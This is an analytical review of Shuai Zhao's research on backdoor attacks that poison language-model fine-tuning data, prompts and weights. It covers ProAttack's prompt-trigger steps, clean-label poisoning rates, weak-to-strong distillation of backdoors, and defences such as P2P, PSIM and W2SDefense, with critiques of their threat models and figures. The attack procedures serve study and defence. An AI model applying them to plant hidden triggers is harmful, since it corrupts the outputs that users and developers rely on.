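# Shuai Zhao's threat models for poisoning the fine-tuning data of language models

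## Zhao's papers and the questions a threat model answers

Fine-tuning means further training a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text. For example, a company that wants a model to sort customer reviews collects labelled reviews and trains the model on them until it sorts new ones reliably. Anyone who can alter those reviews can alter what the model learns. In a backdoor attack, an attacker uses this access to plant a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a word, a sentence, a type of sentence structure or the wording of a prompt.

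Work on such attacks starts from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Two attacks with the same reported success can have very different threat models. For example, one may require the attacker to alter a few lines in a public dataset, and the other to control the whole training run.

Shuai Zhao is a computer scientist who studies backdoors in language models. His personal page, whose newest entry is from May 2025, lists him as a postdoctoral researcher under Anh Tuan Luu at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, with a 2024 doctorate from Jinan University in Guangzhou. Several researchers share his name, but one author index identifies him by these two universities in its entry *Shuai Zhao*, which lists at least 47 papers from 2020 to 2026.

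### A backdoor in a review classifier

Suppose a firm has 1,000 film reviews, half labeled positive and half negative, and fine-tunes a model to predict the label. An attacker adds the same odd phrase to 20 of the negative reviews and leaves their labels, which are correct, unchanged. During training, the phrase always appears with the label "negative", so the model learns to treat it as a sign of a negative review. Later the attacker writes a positive review that contains the phrase, and the model labels it negative. The phrase is the trigger, and "negative" is the target label, the output the attacker wants whenever the trigger is present.

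This is a clean-label attack because every altered example keeps its correct label. In a poisoned-label attack, the attacker would put the phrase into positive reviews and relabel them as negative. The model would learn to link the phrase to the negative label more easily, since nothing else in the reviews accounts for that label, but anyone who read those 20 reviews could see that the labels were wrong.

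Two numbers describe the outcome. Clean accuracy (CA) is the backdoored model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs. If it labels 184 of 200 ordinary reviews correctly, CA is 92%. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that get the attacker's output. If the attacker inserts the phrase into 100 positive reviews and the model labels 97 of them negative, ASR is 97%. The reviews must be positive because a negative review labeled negative would count as a success even if the trigger had no effect. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, therefore compute ASR only over test inputs whose true label is not the target.

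Both numbers need a baseline. A model without a backdoor also misclassifies some positive reviews as negative, so an ASR of a few percent may be ordinary error. For CA, the natural baseline is the accuracy of the same model trained on unaltered data, and the choice of baseline can affect the conclusion. *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2023) reports two baselines, ordinary fine-tuning and fine-tuning with a prompt wrapped around each input. In one test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, with only a handful of training examples, the backdoored model's CA was 14.38 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning but only 2.3 points higher than with prompted fine-tuning. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from the prompt format rather than the poison.

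### The poisoned training set

The same account fits in two lines. Start with *n* training examples, each an input *x* with a label *y*, and let the attacker alter *m* of them:

training set = clean part (*n* − *m* examples) + poisoned part (*m* examples)

poisoning rate = *m* / *n*

In the film example the rate is 20/1,000, or 2%. *P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rate for most of the attacks it tests a defence against. A clean-label attack adds the condition that the altered text *x*′ must have the same correct label as the original *x*.

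A clean-label attacker can use only examples that already carry the target label, so *m* cannot exceed the size of that class. This limits the poisoning rate to 50% in a balanced set with two classes and 25% in one with four. The overall rate also understates the concentration of poison within the target class. Twenty altered reviews make up 2% of the film data but 4% of the negative reviews, which are the only ones the attacker changed.

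The 2023 paper, like the formula above, uses *m* for the number of poisoned examples, but *Breaking PEFT Limitations* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the number of clean ones and indexes the poisoned examples from *m* + 1 to *n*. A reader who assumes *m* means the same thing in both papers will mistake a low poisoning rate for a very high one.

### The main papers

Zhao's threat models appear in six works, written with various co-authors. Four are about attacks or the weaknesses that attacks exploit, one is a survey, and one is mainly about a defence.

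- ProAttack (2023) is the clean-label attack of the *Prompt as Triggers* paper. Zhao and colleagues use the wording of the prompt as the trigger, so the attacker does not have to insert odd words into the text.
- ICLAttack (2024) is the attack of the *Universal Vulnerabilities* paper. Zhao and colleagues tamper with the demonstrations, which are worked examples placed in a prompt so that a model imitates them without training. No weights change.
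- The weight-poisoning study (2024) deals with models that already contain a backdoor when the victim obtains them. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, test whether the backdoor survives the victim's own fine-tuning on clean data, and propose a way to catch triggered inputs.
- The weak-to-strong attack (2024, revised 2025) comes from *Breaking PEFT Limitations*. Zhao and colleagues poison a small model and use it as a teacher that passes the backdoor to a large one.
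- The survey first appeared in June 2024, when Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Large Language Models*, reviewed the field. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) published it the next year under a changed title, as Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*.
- P2P, short for "Poison-to-Poison", is a defence from October 2025. The defender plants a harmless backdoor in order to override an unknown malicious one. It appeared in Findings of ACL 2026, where Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *P2P*, recommend it to companies that offer a model as a service and can put the harmless trigger into the system's own prompt.

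Zhao has also studied newer targets. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026), with Zhao as last author, survey backdoor attacks on language models' reasoning and defences against them.

### Single-task fine-tuning and instruction tuning

Most of the training experiments in these papers fine-tune a model on one classification task. The same datasets recur from paper to paper: film and product reviews to classify as positive or negative, social-media posts to check for offensive language, news stories to sort by topic, and sentences to judge for grammar. In each case the model chooses from a short, fixed list of labels.

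Instruction tuning usually means fine-tuning a model on many tasks at once, each written as an instruction with a response, so that the model will follow instructions it has not seen before. A backdoor planted through a few of these tasks might carry over to others that the attacker never touched, and single-task experiments cannot show whether it does.

The two settings are easy to confuse because some of Zhao's training data look like instructions. In ProAttack, every review comes with a short question about its sentiment, and the model fills in a blank with the answer, but the task is the same in every example. P2P includes a test on an instruction-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA 3.1. This also differs from poisoned instruction tuning, because the simulated attacker added the poison after Meta had finished the instruction tuning, through data for a particular task.

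The later papers go beyond classification, testing the weak-to-strong attack and P2P on writing summaries and solving mathematical problems. Even in these tasks, the attacker's aim can be narrow. For the mathematics task in P2P, Zhao and colleagues set the target output to one fixed number, 0.1, which works much like a classification label. ASR is easy to count in such a case, but it is much harder to define when the attacker wants a slanted or harmful answer that could take many forms.

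In both ICLAttack and the weight-poisoning study, Zhao and co-authors write that their formal set-up extends to other language tasks "without loss of generality". This is fair for the notation, which doesn't require the output to be a class label. But the main experiments in both papers use classification, and the general notation is not evidence that the attacks would work as well on other tasks.

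The source of the data differs as well. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (2024), a survey by another group, notes that instruction tuning relies heavily on crowdsourced data, which developers do not fully control. A stranger can contribute to such data without a contract with the developer. Zhao's papers more often describe a victim who has outsourced a job.

### How the survey sorts attacks

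In their survey, Zhao and colleagues attribute the victim's vulnerability to a lack of computing power. Most users cannot afford to train a large model, so they download an open-source model or give the entire training process to a third-party platform. Either choice lets someone else alter the model before the user receives it.

The individual papers add other reasons why a victim depends on outsiders. In P2P, the victim lacks training data for the task and so uses public datasets or pays outsiders to annotate examples. In ICLAttack, the victim trains nothing and only sends queries to a system that the attacker has set up. These different kinds of dependence give an attacker different powers. A hired annotator can change text and labels but cannot control how the training runs, whereas a platform that trains the model controls both the data and the training.

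The survey classifies attacks by how the backdoor gets in, with three categories based on fine-tuning:

- Full-parameter fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights. ProAttack works this way, on models that are small by present standards.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) updates few weights or only added ones. The common method is LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added beside them. The weak-to-strong attack targets models trained like this.
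- Attacks without fine-tuning leave the weights as they are and work through the prompt, as ICLAttack does.

The scheme is a good guide to what an attack costs, because full-parameter training of a large model is expensive and writing a prompt is nearly free. It also fits the direction the field was moving. In the published version, Zhao and colleagues suggest future work on attacks without fine-tuning and on attacks that are harder to notice.

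Classifying attacks by fine-tuning method is less complete as a guide to threat models. Someone who slips examples into a public dataset and someone who runs all of the victim's training may both be classed under full-parameter fine-tuning, though their powers have little in common. The weight-poisoning study raises a further difficulty because two parties train the model. The attacker plants the backdoor by updating all the weights, and the victim later fine-tunes the result with PEFT, so readers can't tell from a method's name which party used it.

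### Five questions about the attacker

Five questions bring out the differences that a classification by training method leaves hidden.

1. What can the attacker change? The possibilities include training examples, the training process, finished weights and the prompt. What the attacker knows belongs here too. In the weight-poisoning study, Zhao and colleagues separate an attacker who knows the victim's training data and process from one who knows only the task, and who has to prepare the backdoor on a similar dataset.

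2. How much of it can the attacker change? For training data the answer is the poisoning rate, preferably with the raw count beside it. Six altered examples are a trace in a set of 60,000 and almost a fifth of a set of 32. The rate is less informative when the attacker controls the whole prompt or the whole training run, since nothing then limits *m* except the wish to avoid notice.

3. Must the labels stay correct? Zhao's attack papers mostly require it, on the ground that wrong labels make poisoned examples easier to detect. The requirement makes the attack harder to carry out, so an ASR from a clean-label attack and one from a poisoned-label attack are not directly comparable.

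4. Who supplies the trigger when the model is in use? In the film example the attacker types it. ICLAttack has one version in which the user's query must contain the trigger and another in which the trigger sits in the prompt format around the query. With the second, a user who types an ordinary question still gets the attacker's answer.

5. From whom must the attack be hidden? Candidates include a person who reads the training data, a program that filters it for odd words, a developer who checks accuracy before release and the eventual user. Each of them looks at something different. Correct labels may satisfy the reader and high clean accuracy the developer, but neither helps against a filter that searches for unusual phrases. The answer also affects how much the third question matters. Correct labels are valuable to an attacker who contributes to a public dataset that others will inspect.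 They are worth much less to one who runs the training for a victim who never sees the data.

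## Attackers who control the fine-tuning data: correct labels, poisoning rates and stealth

ProAttack uses the wording of a prompt as its trigger, which suits an attacker whose data other people will read. Zhao and colleagues wrap a prompt around every training example, and such a prompt can be worded in many ways without changing its meaning.

### How ProAttack works

The attacker starts with a correctly labeled training set and two prompts for the same task.

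1. The attacker chooses a target label and picks *m* training examples that already have it.
2. The attacker puts the trigger prompt around those *m* examples and leaves their text and labels alone.
3. The attacker puts an ordinary prompt around all the other examples, including the rest of the target class.
4. The model trains on the whole set in the usual way. It learns the task, and it also learns to link the trigger prompt with the target label.
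5. When the model is in use, an input wrapped in the trigger prompt gets the target label, whatever its text says. With the ordinary prompt, the model classifies the input normally.

The poisoning rate counts only the *m* examples with the trigger prompt, but in step 3 the attacker also sets the prompt wording for the other *n* − *m*. At a poisoning rate of 7%, the attacker has therefore set the prompt wording in the whole training set. The wording of the other examples matters because if the trigger prompt also appeared around many examples of other classes, it would no longer predict the label, and the model would be unlikely to learn the link.

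A less powerful attacker, who only contributes examples, might succeed through luck or inside knowledge if the victim's data already use one fixed prompt. Adding examples with a differently worded prompt would then produce the same kind of training set. But a victim who replaces all the supplied prompts with a single one would erase the trigger, since the attacker changed nothing else.

The trigger prompt must also appear when the model is in use, and it cannot be the prompt the system normally uses. If a company wrapped every film review in the trigger prompt, an ASR near 100% would mean that almost every review got the target label. Accuracy on a balanced test would then be about 50%, rather than the roughly 92% that Zhao and colleagues report. So someone has to switch to the trigger prompt for the inputs the attacker cares about. If users write their own prompts, the attacker can do this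 as an ordinary user. If the company's software adds a fixed prompt, the attacker needs access to that software.

In Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples*, Zhao says that users often adopt public or shared prompt templates, and that an attacker could tamper with the prompts in those templates or in open-source datasets. An attacker would control the wording of every example if they published a dataset with prompts already attached, returned formatted training data as a contractor, or ran the platform that trains the model, but not if they only added a few reviews to a public collection. A shared template could also put the trigger into a victim's inputs, but a victim who used it for all inputs would soon see the model give the same answer to everything.

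Xie, Yan and colleagues report in *Shortcuts Arising from Contrast* that clean-label attacks that use prompt triggers also have "significant issues with false activations", meaning that the backdoor can fire when the trigger is absent. Honest users would then get wrong answers and might complain, exposing the attack.

### What correct labels cost the attacker

An attacker who keeps the labels correct can poison only examples from the target class, because any other example would teach the model to link the trigger with a different label. Suppose the target label is "negative" and the attacker puts the trigger prompt around a positive review. If the review keeps its correct label, the model learns to link the trigger with "positive". Changing the label to "negative" would fix this, but the attack would no longer be clean-label.

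The remaining examples are not ideal either, because a negative review labeled negative contains plenty of evidence for its label apart from the trigger. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) explains that examples that are easy to classify have little influence on a model during training, so the model may never learn to use the trigger. The attacker can compensate by poisoning more examples. According to Gupta and Krishna (2023), in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, this can take up to ten times as many poisoned examples as an attack that flips labels.

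ProAttack's main experiments use many poisoned examples. They test two sizes of BERT, a small language model from 2018, on film reviews (SST-2), offensive posts (OLID) and news topics (AG's News).

| Dataset | Training examples | Poisoned examples | Poisoning rate | ASR, BERT base / large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 6,920 | 1,000 | 14.5% | 100% / 99.92% |
| OLID | 11,915 | 1,000 | 8.4% | 100% / 100% |
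| AG's News | 128,000 | 9,000 | 7.0% | 99.54% / 99.03% |

If the classes are about equal in size, the attacker has altered 29% of the target class in SST-2, which has two classes, and 28% in AG's News, which has four. The overall rate is lower for AG's News mostly because it has more classes.

At these rates, keeping the labels correct barely lowers attack success. Poisoned-label attacks that insert rare words also reach 100% on SST-2 in the same comparison. ProAttack beats an earlier clean-label attack by an average of 1.41 points on SST-2 and 4.53 points on AG's News.

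Lower poisoning rates are a harder test. With 1% of the SST-2 data poisoned, You and colleagues found that older attacks succeeded only 7% to 27% of the time. Their own attack, which uses a language model to rewrite text in a chosen style, reached 92% with one style but only 26% with another. ProAttack may need less poison than its first experiments used. In the tests for P2P, it reached about 97% or more on three classification datasets at a poisoning rate of 2%, with much larger models trained with LoRA.

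### Ten examples out of 32

Zhao and colleagues also test ProAttack in a few-shot setting, where the victim has very little training data, usually 16 examples per class, or 32 in total for SST-2. With GPT-NEO, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, ASR on SST-2 rose from 52.19% with two poisoned examples to 84.53% with four, 96.16% with six and 99.89% with ten. Ten examples are 31% of the training set and 62.5% of the 16 examples in the target class.

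The paper's text overstates one result. It reports an ASR above 95% with six poisoned examples on four datasets, including MR, another set of film reviews. The paper's table gives 63.79% for MR with six examples and 83.49% with ten. The grammar dataset, COLA, did pass 95% with six examples but is missing from the sentence, so the authors may have written MR by mistake.

The main few-shot results also depend on choosing the right number of poisoned examples. Zhao and colleagues used between four and ten, depending on the model and dataset, and picked the number that worked best. An attacker who must hand over the data before the victim trains can't try several numbers on the victim's model, and would need a similar model and similar data to test on. The results therefore assume the attacker has knowledge that the poisoning rate doesn't measure.

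Low success rates are hard to interpret because the paper defines ASR as the share of poisoned test samples that the model misclassifies, which includes ordinary errors. With two poisoned SST-2 examples, the large version of BERT had an ASR of 12.83%, but its CA was 88.25%, so it also misclassified 11.75% of ordinary inputs. That difference is little sign of a backdoor. GPT-NEO's 52.19% is probably inflated in the same way, since that model misclassified 23% of ordinary inputs. On datasets with more than two classes, the definition also counts wrong answers that are not the target label. Neither problem casts doubt on the attack when ASR is close to 100%.

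### Four meanings of stealth

Zhao and colleagues describe ProAttack as stealthy, which can mean at least four things: the text reads naturally, the labels are correct, accuracy on clean inputs does not fall, or the attack survives filters.

ProAttack's strength is that its poisoned examples read naturally. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) finds that most existing text backdoors are not subtle, because they use wrong labels or conspicuous triggers. ProAttack's examples are correctly labeled, and their trigger is a prompt that poses the task in a normal way. The dataset as a whole is more suspicious, because a developer who counted how often each prompt appears with each label would find one wording that occurs with only one label.

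Another of Zhao's attacks, Cbat, does not use prompts. *Exploring Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defense in Language Models* (Zhao, Luu and colleagues, 2024) introduces the attack, in which a rewriting model gives the poisoned examples a particular style that becomes the trigger. The attacker does not need to set the wording of the clean examples, as long as few of them already have that style. The drawback is that the attacker must later write or rewrite each triggered input in the same style.

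Rewriting a review makes it harder to guarantee a correct label. ProAttack leaves the review unchanged, so a correct label stays correct, but a rewritten review may lose its original meaning. You et al. therefore had people check their rewritten reviews. Crowd workers barely beat chance even on the original, unpoisoned reviews, so the researchers hired five graduate students to label 600 examples. The crowd workers' failure also matters for the threat model, because correct labels protect an attacker only from readers careful enough to notice wrong ones.

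The amount of training data has a large effect on clean accuracy (CA). In the main BERT experiments, the poisoned models' CA is on average 0.13 points higher than with prompted fine-tuning on clean data. The paper's appendix gives different averages for OLID, which turn the gain into a loss of 0.22 points. Both changes are too small for a developer to notice.

The few-shot losses are much larger. On SST-2, the backdoor lowered CA from 87.92% with clean prompted fine-tuning to 74.30% for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and from 82.87% to 76.06% for GPT-NEO. With ten poisoned examples, XLNet dropped to 53.65%, which is close to guessing. Accuracy rose in some results on other datasets, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that more poison tends to lower it. A victim with only 32 training examples may not know what accuracy to expect, and so might not notice the drop.

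The weakest claim is Zhao and colleagues' statement that ProAttack can "successfully evade detection" by two defences that alter inputs before the model classifies them. ONION looks for words that make a sentence less predictable to a language model, and SCPD rewrites the input into a fixed sentence structure.

| Dataset | ASR without defence, base / large | ASR with ONION, base / large | ASR with SCPD, base / large |
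|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100% / 99.92% | 75.00% / 81.35% | 41.23% / 31.91% |
| OLID | 100% / 100% | 97.48% / 99.58% | 98.91% / 98.74% |
| AG's News | 99.54% / 99.03% | 97.20% / 54.78% | 38.80% / 21.15% |

The claim holds for OLID. On the other two datasets, SCPD stops more than half of the attacks, probably because rewriting the input disturbs the wording that serves as the trigger, but it also lowers clean accuracy by 14 to 16 points. ONION usually stops fewer attacks, but on AG's News with the large model it nearly halves ASR while reducing accuracy by less than one point.

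How well ProAttack evades a defense also depends on the victim's model. When Zhao and colleagues tested it again for P2P, ONION cut its ASR on SST-2 to 16.78% with Alibaba's Qwen-3 but only to 94.41% with Meta's LLaMA 3.1.

Zhao and colleagues extended ProAttack in a 2025 article in *Expert Systems with Applications*, testing it on summaries of radiology reports. According to *Sneakier way to induce AI models into giving wrong answers* (2025), from Nanyang Technological University (NTU), the backdoored model wrongly answered that no treatment was needed 78% to 81% of the time. The article also covers two more defences, translating the text into another language and back, and pruning parts of the model. Help Net Security reports that none of the four defences consistently stopped the attack. But the results again varied, with NTU reporting that 97% to 100% of attacks got through in one scenario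 and 21% to 85% in another.

### Defences and the attacker in P2P

Zhao's clean-label papers also propose defences. The Cbat paper introduces CbatD, which removes suspected poison from the training set by finding the examples with the lowest training loss and calculating how relevant their features are. The *Expert Systems with Applications* article instead proposes fine-tuning with LoRA, because a model with few trainable weights should have less capacity to learn the trigger. This reduced ASR substantially when the added matrices were small, but ProAttack still succeeded under LoRA in the P2P tests, so the protection is not general. Zhao told Help Net Security that LoRA needs careful tuning for each task.

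P2P addresses a broader class of attacker, which includes any outside data supplier or annotator the victim depends on. Zhao and colleagues usually use a poisoning rate of 2%, but they raise it to 5% for an attack that uses sentence structure as its trigger.

This threat model does not require correct labels. In its formal description, the attacker chooses examples at random and makes sure they match the target label, which seems to allow relabeling. If the researchers also relabeled examples for ProAttack, its high success at a 2% poisoning rate would not show that a clean-label attack can work at that rate.

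The defence gives the model a second set of labels. In the film example, 0 means negative and 1 means positive. The defender takes 20% to 30% of the training examples, adds a harmless prompt to each and changes their labels from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 3. The model then trains on these examples together with the original data. In use, the defender adds the harmless prompt to every input, and the model answers 2 or 3, which the defender reads as negative or positive. The attacker's trigger is linked to the answer 0, a label the system no longer uses. For tasks such as writing summaries, the defender adds a fixed prefix to the answers instead of changing labels.

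Zhao and colleagues write the remaining attack success as a formula:

ASR = *α* × *ε* + (1 − *α*) × *β*

Here *α* is the chance that the model answers with a new label, *ε* is the chance that such an answer means what the attacker wanted, and *β* is the chance that the model gives the attacker's answer when it uses an old label instead. For example, if *α* is 0.98, *ε* is 0.05 and *β* is 1, the attack success rate (ASR) is 6.9%.

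The paper concludes that ASR approaches zero because, ideally, *α* approaches 1 and *ε* approaches 0. But a small *ε* means that the malicious trigger has little effect on the new labels, which is what the defence has to achieve. The paper assumes this result without proving it, so the evidence for P2P comes from the experiments.

| Task | ASR without P2P | ASR with P2P |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 94.30–100% | 0.33–13.82% |
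| Product reviews (CR) | 96.94–100% | 2.72–19.73% |
| News topics (AG's News) | 92.13–99.07% | 0–2.0% |
| Mathematical problems | 85.14–94.28% | 0–0.8% |
| Summaries | 91.40–95.60% | 0.2–1.2% |
| Hateful memes (image and text) | 98.53–100% | 7.65–19.38% |

The ranges cover several attacks, except the one for summaries, which covers one attack on two models. Part of the difference between tasks probably comes from ordinary errors. In a task with two classes, every mistake on an input from the non-target class produces the target label, whereas a mistake in arithmetic rarely produces the attacker's chosen number.

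P2P usually has a small effect on clean accuracy. On SST-2, clean accuracy rose by an average of 1.23 points compared with the attacked models, and the largest loss in a test with ten categories was 3.2 points. Accuracy stayed at about 97% on SST-2 when the training data contained no poison, so a company could use the defence without knowing whether its training data was poisoned.

The choice of examples for the harmless backdoor is a weak point. Zhao and colleagues say that the defender can generate these examples with a language model or collect them online, but their method takes them from the suspect dataset. Two percent of a dataset the size of SST-2 is about 138 poisoned examples, and a random 20% to 30% of the data would include about 28 to 42 of them. The defender would then give those examples new labels with the malicious trigger still in place, and the model could also learn the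 attacker's link between trigger and label in the new label set. The low attack success rates suggest that this did little harm at the poisoning rates tested, but Zhao and colleagues list the risk among the paper's limitations.

A company that releases its model for download also cannot be sure that users will add the harmless prompt to every input.

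## Attackers who control weights, training or prompts

An attacker who only supplies training data cannot control how the victim uses it. In other papers, Zhao and his co-authors study attackers with more control, who release a model that already contains a backdoor, run the training for the victim, or write the prompts that surround users' queries.

### Backdoors in released weights

In the weight-poisoning study, Zhao and colleagues test whether a backdoor in a released model survives the victim's fine-tuning on clean data. They consider two attackers. The first has "full data knowledge", for example because the victim outsourced the training. The second, which they consider more realistic, has only "full task knowledge" and a similar dataset, such as a different collection of film reviews. The outsourcing example fits the experiment poorly, because a victim who has paid someone else to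 do all the training has little reason to fine-tune the model again. A better example would be a victim who fine-tunes on a public dataset that the attacker can also download.

The attacker trains all the model's weights on data that include 800 to 1,500 poisoned examples with correct labels. The trigger is a rare string of letters (in the BadNet attack), a fixed sentence (InSent) or a type of sentence structure (SynAttack). Before the victim fine-tunes the model on clean data, every trigger works more than 95% of the time. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on LLaMA-7B after that fine-tuning.

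| Victim's data | Attacker's data | BadNet, full / LoRA | InSent, full / LoRA | SynAttack, full / LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Other film reviews | 33.66% / 100% | 14.19% / 100% | 47.19% / 70.85% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | The same data | 35.97% / 100% | 99.67% / 100% | 92.30% / 98.57% |
| Product reviews (CR) | Film reviews | 99.58% / 100% | 90.23% / 100% | 90.85% / 97.30% |
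| Grammar (COLA) | Film reviews | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 60.89% / 74.76% |

Zhao and colleagues highlight the InSent result in the first row, where ASR stays at 100% after LoRA and two other forms of PEFT but falls to 14.19% after full fine-tuning. They attribute the drop to catastrophic forgetting, a model's tendency to lose old behaviour when it trains on new data. PEFT leaves most of the original weights unchanged, so the model forgets less.

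The other rows show that full fine-tuning does not reliably remove the backdoor. When the attacker had the victim's own data, the same sentence trigger still worked 99.67% of the time. On product reviews, all three attacks had success rates above 90% even though the attacker had only a similar dataset. LoRA never did better than full fine-tuning, and the gap between them ranged from 0 to 86 points.

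The grammar results also suggest that the attacker may need to know less than "full task knowledge" implies. The attacker prepared that backdoor on film reviews, yet two of the three triggers still worked every time on the grammar task. Both tasks have two labels, so the backdoor probably tied the trigger to one of the model's two outputs, regardless of what that output meant.

Zhao and colleagues use this persistence in a defence called the Poisoned Sample Identification Module (PSIM). The defender copies the suspect model and fine-tunes the copy with PEFT on clean examples with random labels. The copy learns nothing useful about film reviews, so its confidence in either label is close to 50% for an ordinary review. But it still links the trigger to the target label, so it is very confident about a review that contains the trigger. The defender runs every input through this copy, rejects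 those it classifies with suspiciously high confidence and sends the rest to the working model.

When the attacker knew only the task, the PSIM defense cut the success rate of BadNet and InSent attacks on LLaMA to 0% on SST-2. SynAttack still succeeded 20% to 50% of the time, depending on how the victim had fine-tuned the model, and 54% to 61% of the time on product reviews. A defender using PSIM doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need clean data, access to the weights and enough computing power to run two models.

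### Training that the victim outsources

In the weak-to-strong paper, the victim hires the attacker to train a large model. Zhao and colleagues ask whether this attacker can save money by using LoRA instead of training all the weights.

Ordinary clean-label attacks do much worse under LoRA. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on SST-2 for OPT, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. The last column adds the paper's own method, the small poisoned teacher.

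| Attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA with poisoned teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.23% | 15.51% | 94.94% |
| InSent | 99.78% | 78.22% | 99.56% |
| SynAttack | 99.01% | 81.08% | 92.08% |
| ProAttack | 99.89% | 37.84% | 95.49% |

Zhao and colleagues explain the low LoRA figures with information bottleneck theory, which treats training as a form of compression. The model turns an input *X* into internal features *Z* and tries to predict the label *Y* from them. In this theory, training minimises

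*I*(*X*; *Z*) − *β* × *I*(*Z*; *Y*)

Here *I*(*X*; *Z*) is how much information the features keep about the input, *I*(*Z*; *Y*) is how much they keep about the label, and *β* sets the weight given to the label information. A clean-label trigger adds little information about the label beyond the rest of the text, so keeping it in the features does little to improve the objective.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model trained with PEFT is especially likely to ignore the trigger, because PEFT updates only a few weights. Their experiments support this, though it doesn't follow from their formula, which has no term for the number of trainable weights. When they raised the share of weights that LoRA updates from 0.12% to 3.68%, BadNet's ASR rose from 15.51% to 74.92%. Correct labels explain only part of the difficulty, since an attack with wrong labels also did worse with LoRA, reaching an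 ASR of 60.84% on SST-2 compared with 100% under full fine-tuning.

In the paper's solution, the attacker first plants the backdoor in a small model by training all its weights, which takes little compute at that size. The attacker then trains the large model with LoRA on poisoned data while also training it to imitate the small model's outputs and internal features. Training one model to imitate another is called knowledge distillation, and it usually has a large teacher and a small student, but here the teacher is the small model.

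With BERT as the teacher, the average attack success rate (ASR) over four large models on SST-2 was between 91% and 99%, depending on the attack. Clean accuracy fell by one or two points. With GPT-2 as the teacher, ASR on OPT ranged from 86% to 92% across the three attacks tested.

The attacker has to poison the large model's training data as well as its teacher. When Zhao and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on clean data with a poisoned teacher, the attack success rate was only about 2%. An attacker who only published a backdoored small model and hoped others would use it as a teacher would therefore have failed in this test.

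The LoRA baselines in the paper vary more than they should. BadNet's attack success rate on OPT is 15.51% in the main results but 54.57% in the test with GPT-2. The number of poisoned examples probably explains this difference. The main experiment apparently used 1,000 of 6,920 examples (14.5%), and the 54.57% figure appears elsewhere in the paper for 1,500 examples (21.7%). It is harder to explain why BadNet's baseline on LLaMA is 64.58% in one table and 9.46% in another. The only stated difference is the data used to poison the teacher, which should not affect a baseline without a teacher.

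### Why LoRA can both block and preserve a backdoor

PEFT makes a victim more vulnerable to backdoors in the weight-poisoning study but hinders the attacker in the weak-to-strong paper. The results differ because the experiments start from different models. The weak-to-strong attacker starts with a clean model and must add a backdoor, whereas the victim in the weight-poisoning study starts with a backdoored model and would have to remove one. LoRA makes a limited change to the starting model, which makes both tasks harder.

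LoRA may therefore offer some protection to someone who fine-tunes a trusted model on untrusted data, but it offers very little if the model itself is untrusted, even when the data is trusted.

Results from P2P, the defence that plants a harmless backdoor, cast doubt on whether LoRA gives even limited protection. Zhao and colleagues trained all their models with LoRA, yet with no defence, the BadNet attack on SST-2 succeeded 99.78% of the time with Qwen-3 and 100% with LLaMA 3.1. The poisoning rate was 2%, or about 138 examples. The weak-to-strong paper used about seven times as many poisoned examples and reported a success rate of 15.51%.

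P2P's threat model does not rule out changed labels, but they are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because wrong labels brought the attack success rate under LoRA to only 60.84% in the weak-to-strong paper.

Model size doesn't explain the difference either. Most of the P2P models have 8 billion parameters, but BadNet also reached 97.81% on a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, which is less than half the size of OPT. In the weak-to-strong paper, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model reached only 30.36% under LoRA.

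The training is a more likely cause. In the P2P experiments, LoRA had larger matrices and a higher learning rate, and the models gave their answers through prompts. The weak-to-strong paper's test with more trainable weights also supports this explanation. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time between the two set-ups, so their separate effects are unknown.

The P2P results also weaken the case for the poisoned teacher. The weak-to-strong attacker runs the training and can choose its settings, so they might not need a teacher if they pick suitable ones.

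### Removing a backdoor with a clean teacher

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* that a larger LoRA did not make a backdoor easier to remove, even if it makes one easier to plant. They fine-tuned backdoored models on clean data with LoRA matrices far larger than those in the weight-poisoning study. On SST-2, BadNet still succeeded 93% to almost 100% of the time.

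This is probably because poisoned data train the model to link the trigger with the target label. Clean data contain no trigger, so training on them doesn't directly correct that link. Any forgetting of the backdoor is a side effect of learning something else, which makes it hard to predict. In the same paper, LoRA alone left SynAttack with an ASR of 17% to 25% on SST-2, but 78% to 95% on news topics.

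The defence in this paper, W2SDefense, reverses the weak-to-strong attack. The defender fine-tunes all the weights of a small clean model on the task, then uses it as a teacher for the large backdoored one. The large model trains with LoRA on clean data and learns to imitate the teacher's outputs and internal features. On SST-2, this cut the attack success rate (ASR) to between 2% and 7% for the BadNet attack and to about 10% for InSent. The defence was weaker against SynAttack on news topics, where ASR remained at 46.80% for Vicuna. Clean accuracy never fell by more than three points in the main tests.

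The defender in this threat model has:

- the weights of the backdoored model, which rules out models available only through an online service
- clean training data for the task
- a small model that is free of backdoors, such as a copy of BERT from its official source
- enough computing power to train the small model fully and the large one with LoRA.

The defender does not need to know the trigger, or even whether the model has a backdoor. On models without a backdoor, average accuracy was 0.12 points higher with the defense than with LoRA alone.

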